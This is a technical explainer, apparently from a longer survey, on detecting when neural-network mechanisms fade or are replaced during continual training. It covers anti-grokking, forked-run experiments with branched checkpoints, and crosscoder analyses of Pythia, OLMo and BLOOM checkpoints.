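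A network can also lose a general solution while it keeps training on the same examples. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking and describe it as a return to chance, but random guessing among ten digits would be right only 10% of the time. Varma and colleagues' theory does not explain the fall, because the network had no weight decay, and adding weight decay made the fall smaller. The conditions were extreme, because with batches of 200 the network passed through the same 1,000 images 2 million times. A model that keeps receiving new text would not normally repeat its data so often.

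Training and test accuracy can't distinguish a model that has not yet found the general solution from one that has lost it. Prakash and Martin propose a way to tell them apart from the weights alone. They shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues computed from the shuffled matrix should stay below a known limit. They call any eigenvalue far above that limit a correlation trap, which shows that the entries themselves are atypical, for example because a few are very large. The first layer had no traps after 100,000 or a million steps, but an average of 7.5 after 10 million.

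*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports the same pattern in a GPT-2-style model. The method suits a live model because it needs only one checkpoint and no data, but Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some traps are harmless. Martin also develops the software that counts the traps, so an independent test would strengthen the evidence.

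### How observers miss a loss

In the picture-labelling experiments, the training loss and ordinary accuracy did not reveal the dissolution, because both strategies gave the right answers on the training distribution. Fresh examples from that distribution would not have revealed it either. To detect dissolution, the probe data must include inputs on which the competing mechanisms give different answers.

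The same could happen to CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant. It might at first refuse a request because it detects that the user wants to break into a computer, and later because the request contains words such as "exploit". If every harmful request in the test set contains one of those words, the refusal rate stays the same. The difference would appear on harmful requests without those words and harmless requests with them.

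Such inputs are hard to choose without knowing the competing mechanism. The 2023 test for memory left the correct label out of the context, so a model using the hybrid could only guess. An observer who used that test on the two-layer model would have seen answering from context decline and almost nothing replace it. Varying the context in several ways, as in the table of strategies, makes at least one test more likely to detect the replacement.

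### Deleted, outcompeted, relocated or unused

A mechanism may stop affecting the output for several reasons, and each needs a different test. Ablation means disabling a component to see what gets worse. Patching means replacing a component's weights or activations with those from another checkpoint or input.

| What happened | What remains in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Nothing that performs the computation | On data that require the mechanism, the model relearns it no faster than a comparable model that never had it |
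| Outcompeted | The mechanism still runs, but another one determines the answer | The old behaviour returns after ablation of the competitor, or on inputs the competitor can't solve |
| Relocated | Other components do the same job | The behaviour survives ablation of the original components, and a search finds others whose ablation removes it |
| Unused | The mechanism is intact, but nothing activates it | Patching in the signals it used to receive restores the behaviour |

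The transformer that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025 shows why one description may not fit a whole mechanism. Between 3 million and 20 million sequences, the hybrid was outcompeting the induction circuit, which could still answer correctly when the hybrid had no usable label. By the end of training, the circuit's first-layer half had largely gone. Its second-layer half remained and would still have answered from context if paired with the first layer from an earlier checkpoint. The second-layer heads stayed where they were and took on a different role, so nothing had relocated.

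Ablating only one connection can make a layer seem unimportant when it still matters. At the end of training, the model was right on 98.7% of sequences in which the right label appeared beside the wrong picture. Removing the first layer's direct effect on the output reduced this only to 98.5%. Removing its effect on the information that second-layer heads copy reduced accuracy to 59.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

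Relearning speed also needs a control, because a network may learn a mechanism quickly when useful parts of it are present, whether or not the complete mechanism ever was. Singh and colleagues trained another model only on sequences that could be solved by the hybrid but not by answering from context. They then transferred its second layer to a network that had to learn to answer from context. The new network learned quickly if the layer was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, although the model that supplied it had never needed to answer from context. Layers from earlier or later did not help.

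On a live model, these tests require older checkpoints to patch from and a separate branch for relearning. Operators who keep only the current weights can still ablate components and try new probe inputs, but they can't check whether an earlier version of one layer would restore a lost behaviour.

### Why a claim about a mechanism needs a date

The 2022 study of picture labelling, which stopped at 500,000 steps, supported one account of what its models had learned, and the longer runs of 2023 supported another. The regression model with 64 rules would have looked like a general problem solver at step 9,200 and a specialist at step 150,000. Prakash and Martin's digit classifier had memorised its examples by 100,000 steps, generalised well at one million and had lost much of that ability by 10 million. Each account is accurate for its checkpoint, but the description of a model depends on where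 the experiment stops.

A live model has no final checkpoint at which to settle whether a mechanism persists, so a claim that it does should name the checkpoint, the probe data and the test. For example, CodeBot's evaluators could report that the refusal mechanism still determined the answer on a stated set of requests at Tuesday's checkpoint, but they would have to repeat the test to make the same claim about Friday's.

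These experiments do not establish how often a model should be tested for the loss of a mechanism. In the 12-layer models that Singh and colleagues trained in 2025, answering from context declined much more slowly than in the two-layer models and had not disappeared when the runs ended. The time a small model takes to lose a mechanism is therefore a poor guide to how long a larger one will keep it.

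## Changed-data experiments: telling data-driven change from intrinsic development

A mechanism can disappear while the data stay the same, so when a live model loses one, new data may not be the cause. Each checkpoint in a streaming run has had more training than the one before it and has also seen newer data, so a single sequence of checkpoints can't show which of the two caused a change.

Intrinsic development is the change that would have occurred if training had continued on the old data distribution. Data-driven change is whatever the new data adds to or takes away from that. Measuring either requires a second copy of the model that keeps training on the old data.

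### Whether the model changed or the test did

An observer should first check that the model has changed at all, because a measurement can move when only the probe data do. Let $M$ be a measurement, $w_0$ and $w_1$ the weights at an earlier and a later checkpoint, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the probe data at those two times. Then

$$M(w_1,q_1) - M(w_0,q_0) = [M(w_1,q_0) - M(w_0,q_0)] + [M(w_1,q_1) - M(w_1,q_0)]$$

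The first bracket replaces the weights and keeps the old probe data, so it measures change in the model. The second replaces the probe data and keeps the new weights, so it measures the effect of changing the probe data. If the probe data is the same at both checkpoints, the second bracket is zero.

The result depends on whether the probe data or the weights are replaced first. For the invented LLC estimate that rose from 40 to 55, replacing the probe data first attributed 6 points to the probe data and 9 to the model. The formula replaces the weights first. The new weights gave 41 on the old data, so it attributes 1 point to the model and 14 to the probe data. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 8 points because the model changed mainly in how it handles the new data, and that change barely affects the estimate on the old data. An observer who publishes the estimate for every pairing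 of weights and probe data doesn't have to choose an order.

### Two branches from one checkpoint

Researchers can use fixed probe data to measure how much a model changed, but not why. To find the cause, they can copy a checkpoint and train the copies separately. One copy continues on fresh samples from the old distribution, and the other trains on the new data for the same number of tokens with the same settings. Barez and colleagues use the term "forked-run experiment" for this kind of comparison, where the continuations differ in a single factor.

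Suppose a test scores how strongly a mechanism determines the model's answers, with these invented results on the same probe data:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint at the branch point | 0.80 |
| Branch that continued on the old data | 0.74 |
| Branch that trained on the new data | 0.55 |

The score would have fallen by 0.06 on the old data, so the intrinsic change is −0.06 and the data-driven change is −0.19. Someone watching only the live model would see the score fall from 0.80 to 0.55 and might attribute the whole drop to the new data. The old-data branch's score can also rise. If it had risen to 0.85, the data-driven change would be −0.30, which is larger than the visible drop of 0.25.

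The researchers need several branches of each kind, because two copies trained on the same data in different orders also end up different. Suppose they train three of each, and the averages are 0.74 on the old data and 0.55 on the new. If the old-data branches score 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 and the new-data branches score 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59, both effects are much larger than the random variation between branches. If the old-data branches score 0.64, 0.74 and 0.84 and the new-data branches score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, the data-driven change is only about 2.3 times its standard error (the typical random error in an estimate), and the intrinsic change is no larger than its standard error. The researchers could then say that the new data probably damaged the mechanism, but not whether the mechanism was already weakening.

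This design treats the new data as a single cause. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) give a method for narrowing down which documents matter. They choose test questions on which a model shows some behaviour and search the text it saw between two checkpoints for documents that might be responsible. They then edit those documents and retrain from the earlier checkpoint. For example, to test whether a model learned that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both, researchers could edit the text so that the two names no longer appear together. Any difference between the retrained checkpoint and the original is an effect of the edit. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that the edited documents need not be the only cause of the behaviour. In their case studies on factual knowledge and gender bias, they found that existing methods for finding the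 relevant documents do not fully explain what a model can do.

The branch also has to start before the mechanism changes, which requires frequent checkpoints. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies which training samples lead to induction heads. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart for its experiments, so the researchers trained new versions of the four smallest models and saved many more checkpoints while the heads were forming. They ranked training samples by their estimated influence on the heads and used the top-ranked ones to alter the data from a chosen step.

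### How far copies drift apart by chance

Frankle and colleagues, among others, used a method called spawning to measure the effect of chance. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and continued training both on the same data in different random batches. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* summarises the results. Copies made early in training ended up in separate valleys of the loss landscape, while copies made late ended up in the same valley, even though their weights were far apart.

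The paper adds a more sensitive test on two image classifiers. The researchers trained two copies of each classifier on identical batches and changed the weights of one copy by about $10^{-7}$ at a chosen step. They then measured the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the average loss at its ends. In one classifier, VGG-16, a change made before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier later, and the two copies disagreed on many test images. The same change made afterwards had little effect.

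This is encouraging for branches from a mature model, since they should differ less by chance than branches from a young one. But the classifiers trained on one fixed set of images, so the spawning experiments did not test whether a large shift in the data can make a model sensitive to noise again. Researchers should therefore measure how much branches vary by chance on both the old and the new data, instead of assuming that the variation is the same. They should also compare how the branches behave instead of how far apart their weights are, because late copies can have distant weights and still behave alike.

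### Settings that change along with the data

Engineers often change the learning rate when they change the data, and the branches then differ for reasons unrelated to the data. Restarting a run can have a similar effect. Common optimizers scale each update using running averages of past gradients, so a branch restarted without those averages takes different steps at first, whatever data it receives. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore restart from the saved optimizer state as well as the weights.

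*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of one training setting. All its training branches start from step 4,000 of a language model with about 22.5 million weights. A control branch keeps the peak learning rate at 0.04 and the batch size at 16, and four others each halve or double one of the two. The researchers measure every branch's loss on the same 32 sequences. A changed-data experiment needs the same kind of control, one that differs from the other branches only in its data.

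The best-documented switch of data in a language model run is in the GPT-2 run that Xu (2026) studied in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*. At step 17,800 the training text changed from a collection called FineWeb to one called OpenWebText, which *Spectral Edge Dynamics* counts as a phase transition. Xu took the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, saved every 200 steps, and used ten differences at a time to calculate how strongly training was moving the weights along each of its main directions. The ratio between the third and fourth strengths dropped abruptly at the switch. Three statistical methods placed the change at step 18,000 or 18,200, at most 400 steps after the switch.

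The text was not all that changed:

| | Up to step 17,600 | From step 17,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
| Learning rate | Cosine schedule | Constant, at 0.00003 |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 | Apple M4 Max |

The 60 checkpoints analysed, from step 13,800 to step 25,600, form one continuous sequence, so the analysis includes no branch that stayed on FineWeb. The method detected a change at the switch, but the data, the learning rate or both could have caused it. A change in the learning rate alone can alter the ratio, because a group of ten differences that spans the switch then mixes steps of different sizes.

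Xu's other experiment is a further reason for caution, because the corresponding ratio collapsed without any change of data. Four models with different random seeds trained on a single collection of simple stories for 10,000 steps. In all four, the ratio rose, levelled off, and then collapsed at around step 7,500.

Xu also chose which ratio to follow by comparing each ratio with the validation loss over the whole run. The ratio of third to fourth had the strongest correlation, 0.87. The ratio of second to third, which mattered most in the story models, had the weakest, 0.21. Someone monitoring a live model would have to choose a ratio before the switch, and would have chosen the wrong one by relying on the smaller models.

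Training three branches from step 17,600 on the same hardware would have identified the cause. The first would keep FineWeb and the old learning-rate schedule, the second would keep FineWeb but use the new constant rate, and the third would switch to OpenWebText at the constant rate. The first two would differ only in learning rate, and the last two only in training text.

### What a change of task does to features

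Continual learning is the study of models that learn from a changing stream of data. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task ruins performance on an old one. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe what happens to individual features. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Masip and colleagues write each feature as a vector $\phi_i$, whose length is the strength with which the network represents it, and define its allocated capacity as

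$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. If two features of length 1 point 60 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 0.8. If one of them shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. A feature can become harder to read because it shrinks or because it turns towards another. It can also become harder to read while keeping its capacity, if later layers still read its old direction. This is called readout misalignment.

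In a simplified model where the features are known, the average change in a feature's vector during a training step on the new task is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\left(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\right)w$$

Here $w$ is the new task's readout vector for the features, and $\gamma_j$ is how much the task relies on feature $j$. $\Sigma_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together in the new data, and $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the new labels. If the new data never activate a feature, both terms in the bracket are zero and the feature doesn't change. If the data activate a feature that doesn't help predict the labels, $\beta_i$ is zero and the other features' updates move it.

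Simulations with 80 features in 20 dimensions agreed with this. The model forgot almost nothing when tasks used separate features. When tasks shared all their features, it lost an average of 36% of its original score on earlier tasks if the shared features were uninformative for the new task, 33% if they had the opposite meaning, and 21% if they had the same meaning. New data that resemble the old may therefore cause more forgetting than data on an unrelated subject, though deeper versions of the model forgot some of what they had learned even when tasks shared no features.

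Weight decay complicates the idea of a data-driven change, because a feature keeps its strength only if training on data that use it offsets the decay. When those data stop arriving, the feature fades even though nothing in the new data acts against it. Comparison with a branch that continues on the old data would correctly identify the fading as data-driven, but a search of the new documents would not reveal the cause.

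Masip and colleagues also looked for these effects in a small vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model. They trained it to recognise ten kinds of picture in five successive tasks, with two kinds in each. They then fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints from all five tasks and tracked the five most important features for each task. They repeated this with four seeds. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped as the model learned new ones. The features' overlap stayed fairly stable while their lengths shrank, which suggests that the features faded.

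To test whether misalignment alone explained the lost accuracy, the researchers built new classifiers for the old tasks from the features' current directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely improved for the others. In another version, a single classifier covered all ten kinds of picture, and the features faded less sharply and overlapped more than they had with a separate classifier for each task. The pictures arrived in the same order in both versions, so the data alone did not determine the kind of damage.

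The experiment has no branch that kept training on dogs and trucks. More training on those pictures would be very unlikely to ruin the model's accuracy on them, so the loss of accuracy is almost certainly data-driven. The cause of the shrinking features is less clear, since a feature's length might also change with further training on the same task. The learning rate may matter too, because the setup lists cosine annealing and 100 epochs for each task, which suggests that the rate jumped back up at every switch. Weight decay can't be responsible, because the researchers set it to zero. They call the results preliminary and have not tested how much the findings depend on the particular crosscoder.

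Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, built artificial data so that they would know every feature in advance and wouldn't need a crosscoder. In two of their settings, a network had to represent 50 features in nine or five dimensions. Each task used its own set of features, and the network also trained on stored examples from earlier tasks. Overlap between features dipped when a new task began, then recovered and kept growing. The features that lost the most strength were weakly represented and overlapped heavily with others, while strong features largely kept their strength even when they overlapped with many others.

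The dips are better evidence of a data-driven effect than the growth is, because they recurred at the start of new tasks and intrinsic development would not be expected to follow the task schedule. The growth could come from the new tasks or from longer training, and again no run stayed on the first task for comparison. Wasilewski and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically by fitting an equation that predicts each feature's change in strength from its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared. The equation's terms varied between fits, although the main pattern held. The equation also describes only strength, which they did not connect to accuracy.

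### When the two parts don't add up

How much of a change is data-driven rather than intrinsic depends on when the new data arrive. Barez and colleagues recount that Achille and colleagues found in 2019 that degrading the data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. A branch taken at one checkpoint therefore measures the effect of the new data only at that point in training.

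Several changes of data can also interact. Suppose that the developers of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, added more code and users' feedback in the same month, and that four branches from the same checkpoint give these scores for its refusal mechanism:

| Data in the branch | Score |
|---|---|
| Old data only | 0.74 |
| Old data and more code | 0.66 |
| Old data and feedback | 0.70 |
| Old data, more code and feedback | 0.55 |

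The code alone causes a drop of 0.08 and the feedback alone causes a drop of 0.04, but together they cause a drop of 0.19. The extra 0.07 comes from the combination and can't be attributed to either source alone. The result might also change if the code arrived a week before the feedback. Training on the code first could weaken the mechanism enough for the feedback to remove it, while the opposite order might leave it intact.

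The old-data branch can run out of old data. If the operators repeat the data, the branch will start to memorise them, and the comparison will include the effects of that memorisation. Xu's GPT-2 model began to overfit OpenWebText about 4,400 steps after the switch. Operators need a reserve of old text that the model has not yet seen. Even a large reserve is not enough for a model that trains on users' reactions to its own answers, because the stored reactions are to an earlier version's answers.

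### What branches cost and what can replace them

Three branches of each kind make six runs, and one of them can be the live model, so the experiment adds five. If Cursor did this for one of its five-hour cycles each week, training would take about 15% more compute. Doing it for every cycle would take six times the usual compute. Short branches also miss slow changes, and longer ones take more compute. The Japanese models that Liu and colleagues trained moved to a new corpus for 4.2 trillion tokens. A single control branch of that length would have added more than a third to the training of each model, and five would have used nearly twice as many tokens as the original run.

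Without a branch, the easiest precaution is to hold back some old data and test every checkpoint on them. A rise in loss on these data suggests that the new data caused forgetting, because training on the old distribution would normally keep that loss level or falling. A steady loss shows much less, because a model can lose a mechanism while its loss falls, as happened on fixed data in the picture-labelling experiments.

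An observer can also extend the trend from before the switch and compare it with what follows. In Xu's run, validation loss fell by 0.042 over the 3,800 steps before the last FineWeb checkpoint, and then by 0.129 in the next 200 steps, nearly 60 times the earlier pace. Such a sudden drop is unlikely to be intrinsic, but it could come from any of the things that changed at step 17,800, including the validation text if that switched as well. A gradual shift in the data causes no such sudden change, and the earlier trend is a poor guide when the model is going through an intrinsic transition.

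Operators who control the order of the data can do better by breaking the link between time and data. They could hold a few weeks of new data in a buffer and release it in random order, mixed with older text. For example, they could add a new source to 10 of the next 20 training cycles, chosen at random. If a mechanism's score falls by an average of 0.012 in the cycles with the source and 0.003 in the others, the source lowers the score by about 0.009 per cycle. The random choice makes it unlikely that intrinsic development explains the difference. But the 20 cycles share one model, so a drop caused by one cycle can appear in the next, and a slow effect would spread over both groups and mostly vanish from the comparison. Shuffling also delays new data, which may defeat the purpose of updating the model continuously.

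A full set of branches may still be feasible on a much smaller model that receives the same two streams of data. This would show whether the new data can weaken the mechanism in some model of the same design. It would be weak evidence of how soon or how much the mechanism would weaken in the larger model, since larger models may lose a mechanism much more slowly.

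## Released checkpoints: crosscoders fitted across a finished run

Few research groups can afford to train branches of a large language model, but anyone can download the checkpoints that some developers publish. Researchers have fitted crosscoders to these checkpoints to describe when features form, strengthen and fade. The runs had ended before the analysis began, so the researchers could not change them.

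### One code and many decoders

A researcher who fits a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint must then match features across checkpoints. This matching is error-prone because two autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to avoid it. Others used crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version before anyone applied them to pretraining checkpoints.

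To fit a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through every chosen checkpoint $c$ and record the activations $x_c$ at one layer. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, a matrix that turns its activations into one score per feature. The crosscoder adds up the scores from all the checkpoints and sets negative totals to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b\Big)$$

The result is a single code $f$ for each token of text, with one number per feature. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the common code:

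$$\hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c$$

Feature $i$ therefore has one activation $f_i$ on a given token but a separate direction, $W^c_{\text{dec},i}$, at each checkpoint. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c-\hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises each feature in proportion to how much it adds to the reconstruction, so that only a few features are active at a time. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

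The length of a feature's direction, called its decoder norm, measures how strong the feature is at each checkpoint. If a feature helps to rebuild late activations but not early ones, any length in the early decoder adds both error and penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. With an activation of 2 and decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1, the feature adds nothing at the first checkpoint, a vector of length 1 at the second and a vector of length 2 at the third. To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

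$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{c_1}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert+\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

The common code also lets later checkpoints affect the description of earlier ones. Suppose the encoders contribute 0.1 on one token from a checkpoint at 1 billion training tokens, 0.3 from one at 4 billion and 0.9 from one at 286 billion, and $b$ is −1. The total is 0.3, so the feature is active. Without the last checkpoint, the total would be −0.6 and the feature would be inactive, even though the first two checkpoints are unchanged.

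### Grammar features at a few chosen checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* fits crosscoders to checkpoints of three language models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. It selects the checkpoints based on accuracy on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi", and on how similar the middle layer's activations are between every pair of checkpoints.

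In Pythia, accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. The researchers used checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. For both models, the researchers included the final checkpoint because they wanted to know which features the fully trained model contained.

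The selected checkpoints are concentrated early in training. The analysis used no Pythia checkpoint between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a gap that covers nearly 99% of the run. The crosscoder would miss any feature that formed and disappeared within that gap.

A feature can be strong without affecting the task, so the researchers also estimated each feature's indirect effect. They scored a model on a sentence by

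$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{correct verb})$$

and defined the indirect effect as the rise in $m$ when the feature's activation is set to zero. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, and that disabling a feature changes these to 0.4 and 0.3. The score rises from −1.10 to −0.29, so the indirect effect is 0.81. Disabling thousands of features one by one takes too long, so they estimated all the effects at once from the gradient of $m$ at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation. The relative indirect effect then compares two checkpoints:

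$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^{c_2}_i|}{|\mathrm{IE}^{c_1}_i|+|\mathrm{IE}^{c_2}_i|}$$

With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the total. If the feature in the example had an effect of 0.27 at an earlier checkpoint and 0.81 at a later one, the ratio would be 0.75. The researchers assigned features above 0.7 to the later checkpoint, so a feature "specific to" one checkpoint can still be present at the other. They also set effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature whose effect grew from 0.09 to 0.11 would score 1.00 and look entirely new. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that favoured the correct verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb at another could score 0.5 and look stable.

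To check the measure, they disabled, one at a time, the ten most influential features for each grammar task and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. The relative indirect effect predicted the ratio of damage well, with an average rank correlation of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the relative decoder norm. This is partly expected, since the relative indirect effect estimates nearly what the test measured, but it does confirm that the decoder norm is a poorer guide to a feature's use.

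Early Pythia features often detected particular word endings, such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, some features detected plural nouns that describe people, and others detected multi-word nouns. Detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", mattered mainly at the final checkpoint, long after accuracy had stopped rising. In BLOOM, many early features worked in a single language, and later ones responded to the same grammatical role in several. But the overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens, then rose between 55 billion and 341 billion.

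Some of the turnover after 4 billion tokens may come from the crosscoder's dictionary. The researchers found that the important features among Pythia's 100 most influential were mainly common to the 4-billion and 286-billion checkpoints. Yet only one of the 24 features in their detailed list, drawn from the top ten at each checkpoint, falls in that group. Seven are specific to 4 billion tokens and nine to 286 billion. The 4-billion group includes a detector for regular plural nouns, and the 286-billion group includes one for plural nouns in technical writing. These detectors could represent two separate concepts, or the dictionary could have given one concept two entries.

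The crosscoders also rebuilt some checkpoints much better than others. To measure this, the researchers replaced a model's middle-layer activations with the reconstruction and recorded how much its loss rose:

| Model | Earliest of three checkpoints | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A rise of 0.54 is the same as multiplying the probability of the correct next token by about 0.58 on average. The researchers note that early checkpoints already have a high loss, so it has less room to rise. Even so, the three-way Pythia crosscoder does worst at describing the final checkpoint, which they used to represent the fully trained model.

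### A turning point near step 1,000

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted one crosscoder to 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. Twenty of the 32 come before step 10,000. The paper studied Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using up to 98,304 features for the smaller one.

A modified crosscoder counts a feature as active at a checkpoint only if the feature's score multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 and decoder norms of 0.1 and 0.8, the products are 0.2 and 1.6, so the feature is inactive at the first checkpoint and active at the second. A single score can therefore describe a feature that switches on during training.

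To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's strength, they trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict from the raw activations when the feature would be active. The probe's error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoders also reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as sparse autoencoders fitted to that checkpoint alone.

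Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Most features also turned sharply around then, to a direction almost at right angles to the old one, and rotated slowly afterward. The timing is approximate because the nearest checkpoints on either side are at steps 512 and 2,000.

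Ge and colleagues explain the turn by dividing training into two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Its loss approaches the lowest value possible with only this knowledge. In the feature learning phase, the model reduces the loss further by forming sparse features that overlap in activation space. As further evidence, they added up the features' capacities, the measure of overlap that Masip and colleagues used to study forgetting. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model.

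The same two-phase pattern appeared in two more Pythia runs with different random seeds and in a version of GPT-2. Fitting the crosscoder to a different text collection or to half as many checkpoints also produced the pattern. It couldn't be tested in OLMo or BLOOM, because neither has public checkpoints from early enough in training.

Within the second phase, simple features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 random features, and the ratings correlated weakly (0.31) with when each feature peaked, accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

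Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, but this figure depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. A feature that formed at step 1,000 could appear in at most 21 checkpoints, so 60% means that it lasted almost to the end. A feature that formed at step 14,000 could appear in at most 12, or 38%, even if it lasted to the end.

Stecher and colleagues matched features across separately fitted autoencoders and, in their smaller model, lost track of more than half of even the most widely active ones before the last step. Fitting autoencoders separately probably exaggerates turnover, because some features fail to match by chance. A crosscoder may understate it, because it has a limited number of features and merges similar ones to stay within that limit. The true rate of loss could lie between the two.

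Crosscoders can also split one concept into several features that exist at different times in training. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared and vanished abruptly, and their periods did not overlap. Larger dictionaries contained more of these features, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them. They think the concept's activation pattern shifted slightly during training and a large dictionary had room for a separate feature for each version. They call this splitting rare, and it mainly affects features that are active often.

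Someone who monitors a refusal mechanism this way could think it had dissolved when it had only split. They can check whether another feature with a similar direction appears as the first one disappears. Ge and colleagues looked for directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

### Which features carry out a task

Ge and colleagues also measured which features carry out particular tasks. One task was agreement across an intervening phrase, as in "The teachers near the desk are". For each sentence $x$ they made a changed version $\tilde{x}$, such as one with a singular subject, and gave feature $i$ the attribution score

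$$\left[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\right]\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where $m$ here measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. A feature with an activation of 3 on the plural sentence and 0.5 on the singular one, and a gradient of 0.2, has a score of 0.5. In practice they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations.

Two features that recognise plural nouns emerged first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb. Three of the later features took turns as the largest contributor, so the model kept performing the task while the features behind it changed. Disabling a few tens of the top features destroyed performance, and keeping only those features largely restored it. The exception was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", where disabling the top features damaged performance but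 keeping only those features did not restore it.

These tests are causal in the limited sense that they show a checkpoint needs certain features to perform the task, but they don't show why training produced those features. The ranking is also retrospective, because the researchers ordered features by their average score over all 32 checkpoints. A feature that became important late in training could rank highly at a checkpoint where it did nothing.

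### When the output layer lags behind

Accuracy and indirect effects both depend on the model's final layer of weights, the readout. This matrix has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the product of its row with the last activation vector $h$. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the values at a later checkpoint, the change in the score has three parts:

$$h'\cdot w'_v - h\cdot w_v = (h'-h)\cdot w_v + h\cdot(w'_v-w_v) + (h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

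A model may therefore start to answer correctly because its activations changed, because its readout changed, or both. In an invented example with two dimensions, a plural subject gives the activation vector (0, 1) and a singular one gives (0, −1). If the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is" equals (1, 0), the dot product with either activation is zero, so the model scores both verbs equally. A linear probe on the second dimension would still be right every time. If the difference between the rows becomes (1, 1), the model starts to answer correctly with the same activations.

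*Learning to Read Out* studies how the readout develops by fitting a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. Each row of the readout takes the place of a token of text, and the crosscoder rebuilds all the rows at 32 checkpoints from one dictionary. This needs only the saved weights. The researchers applied it to three Pythia models and to OLMo-2-7B, and the dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows.

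The reorganization score is used to find when the readout changed most. It combines six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features' directions rotated, and is high only when several of them are high together. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training.

Six noisy curves could peak together by chance, so the researchers compared the score with a circular-shift null. They shifted each curve along the run by its own random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and recalculated the score. This keeps each curve's shape but breaks the alignment between curves. If each curve had a single spike among the 31 gaps between checkpoints, random shifts would align all six about once in 29 million tries. Real curves are broader, so chance alignments are more common.

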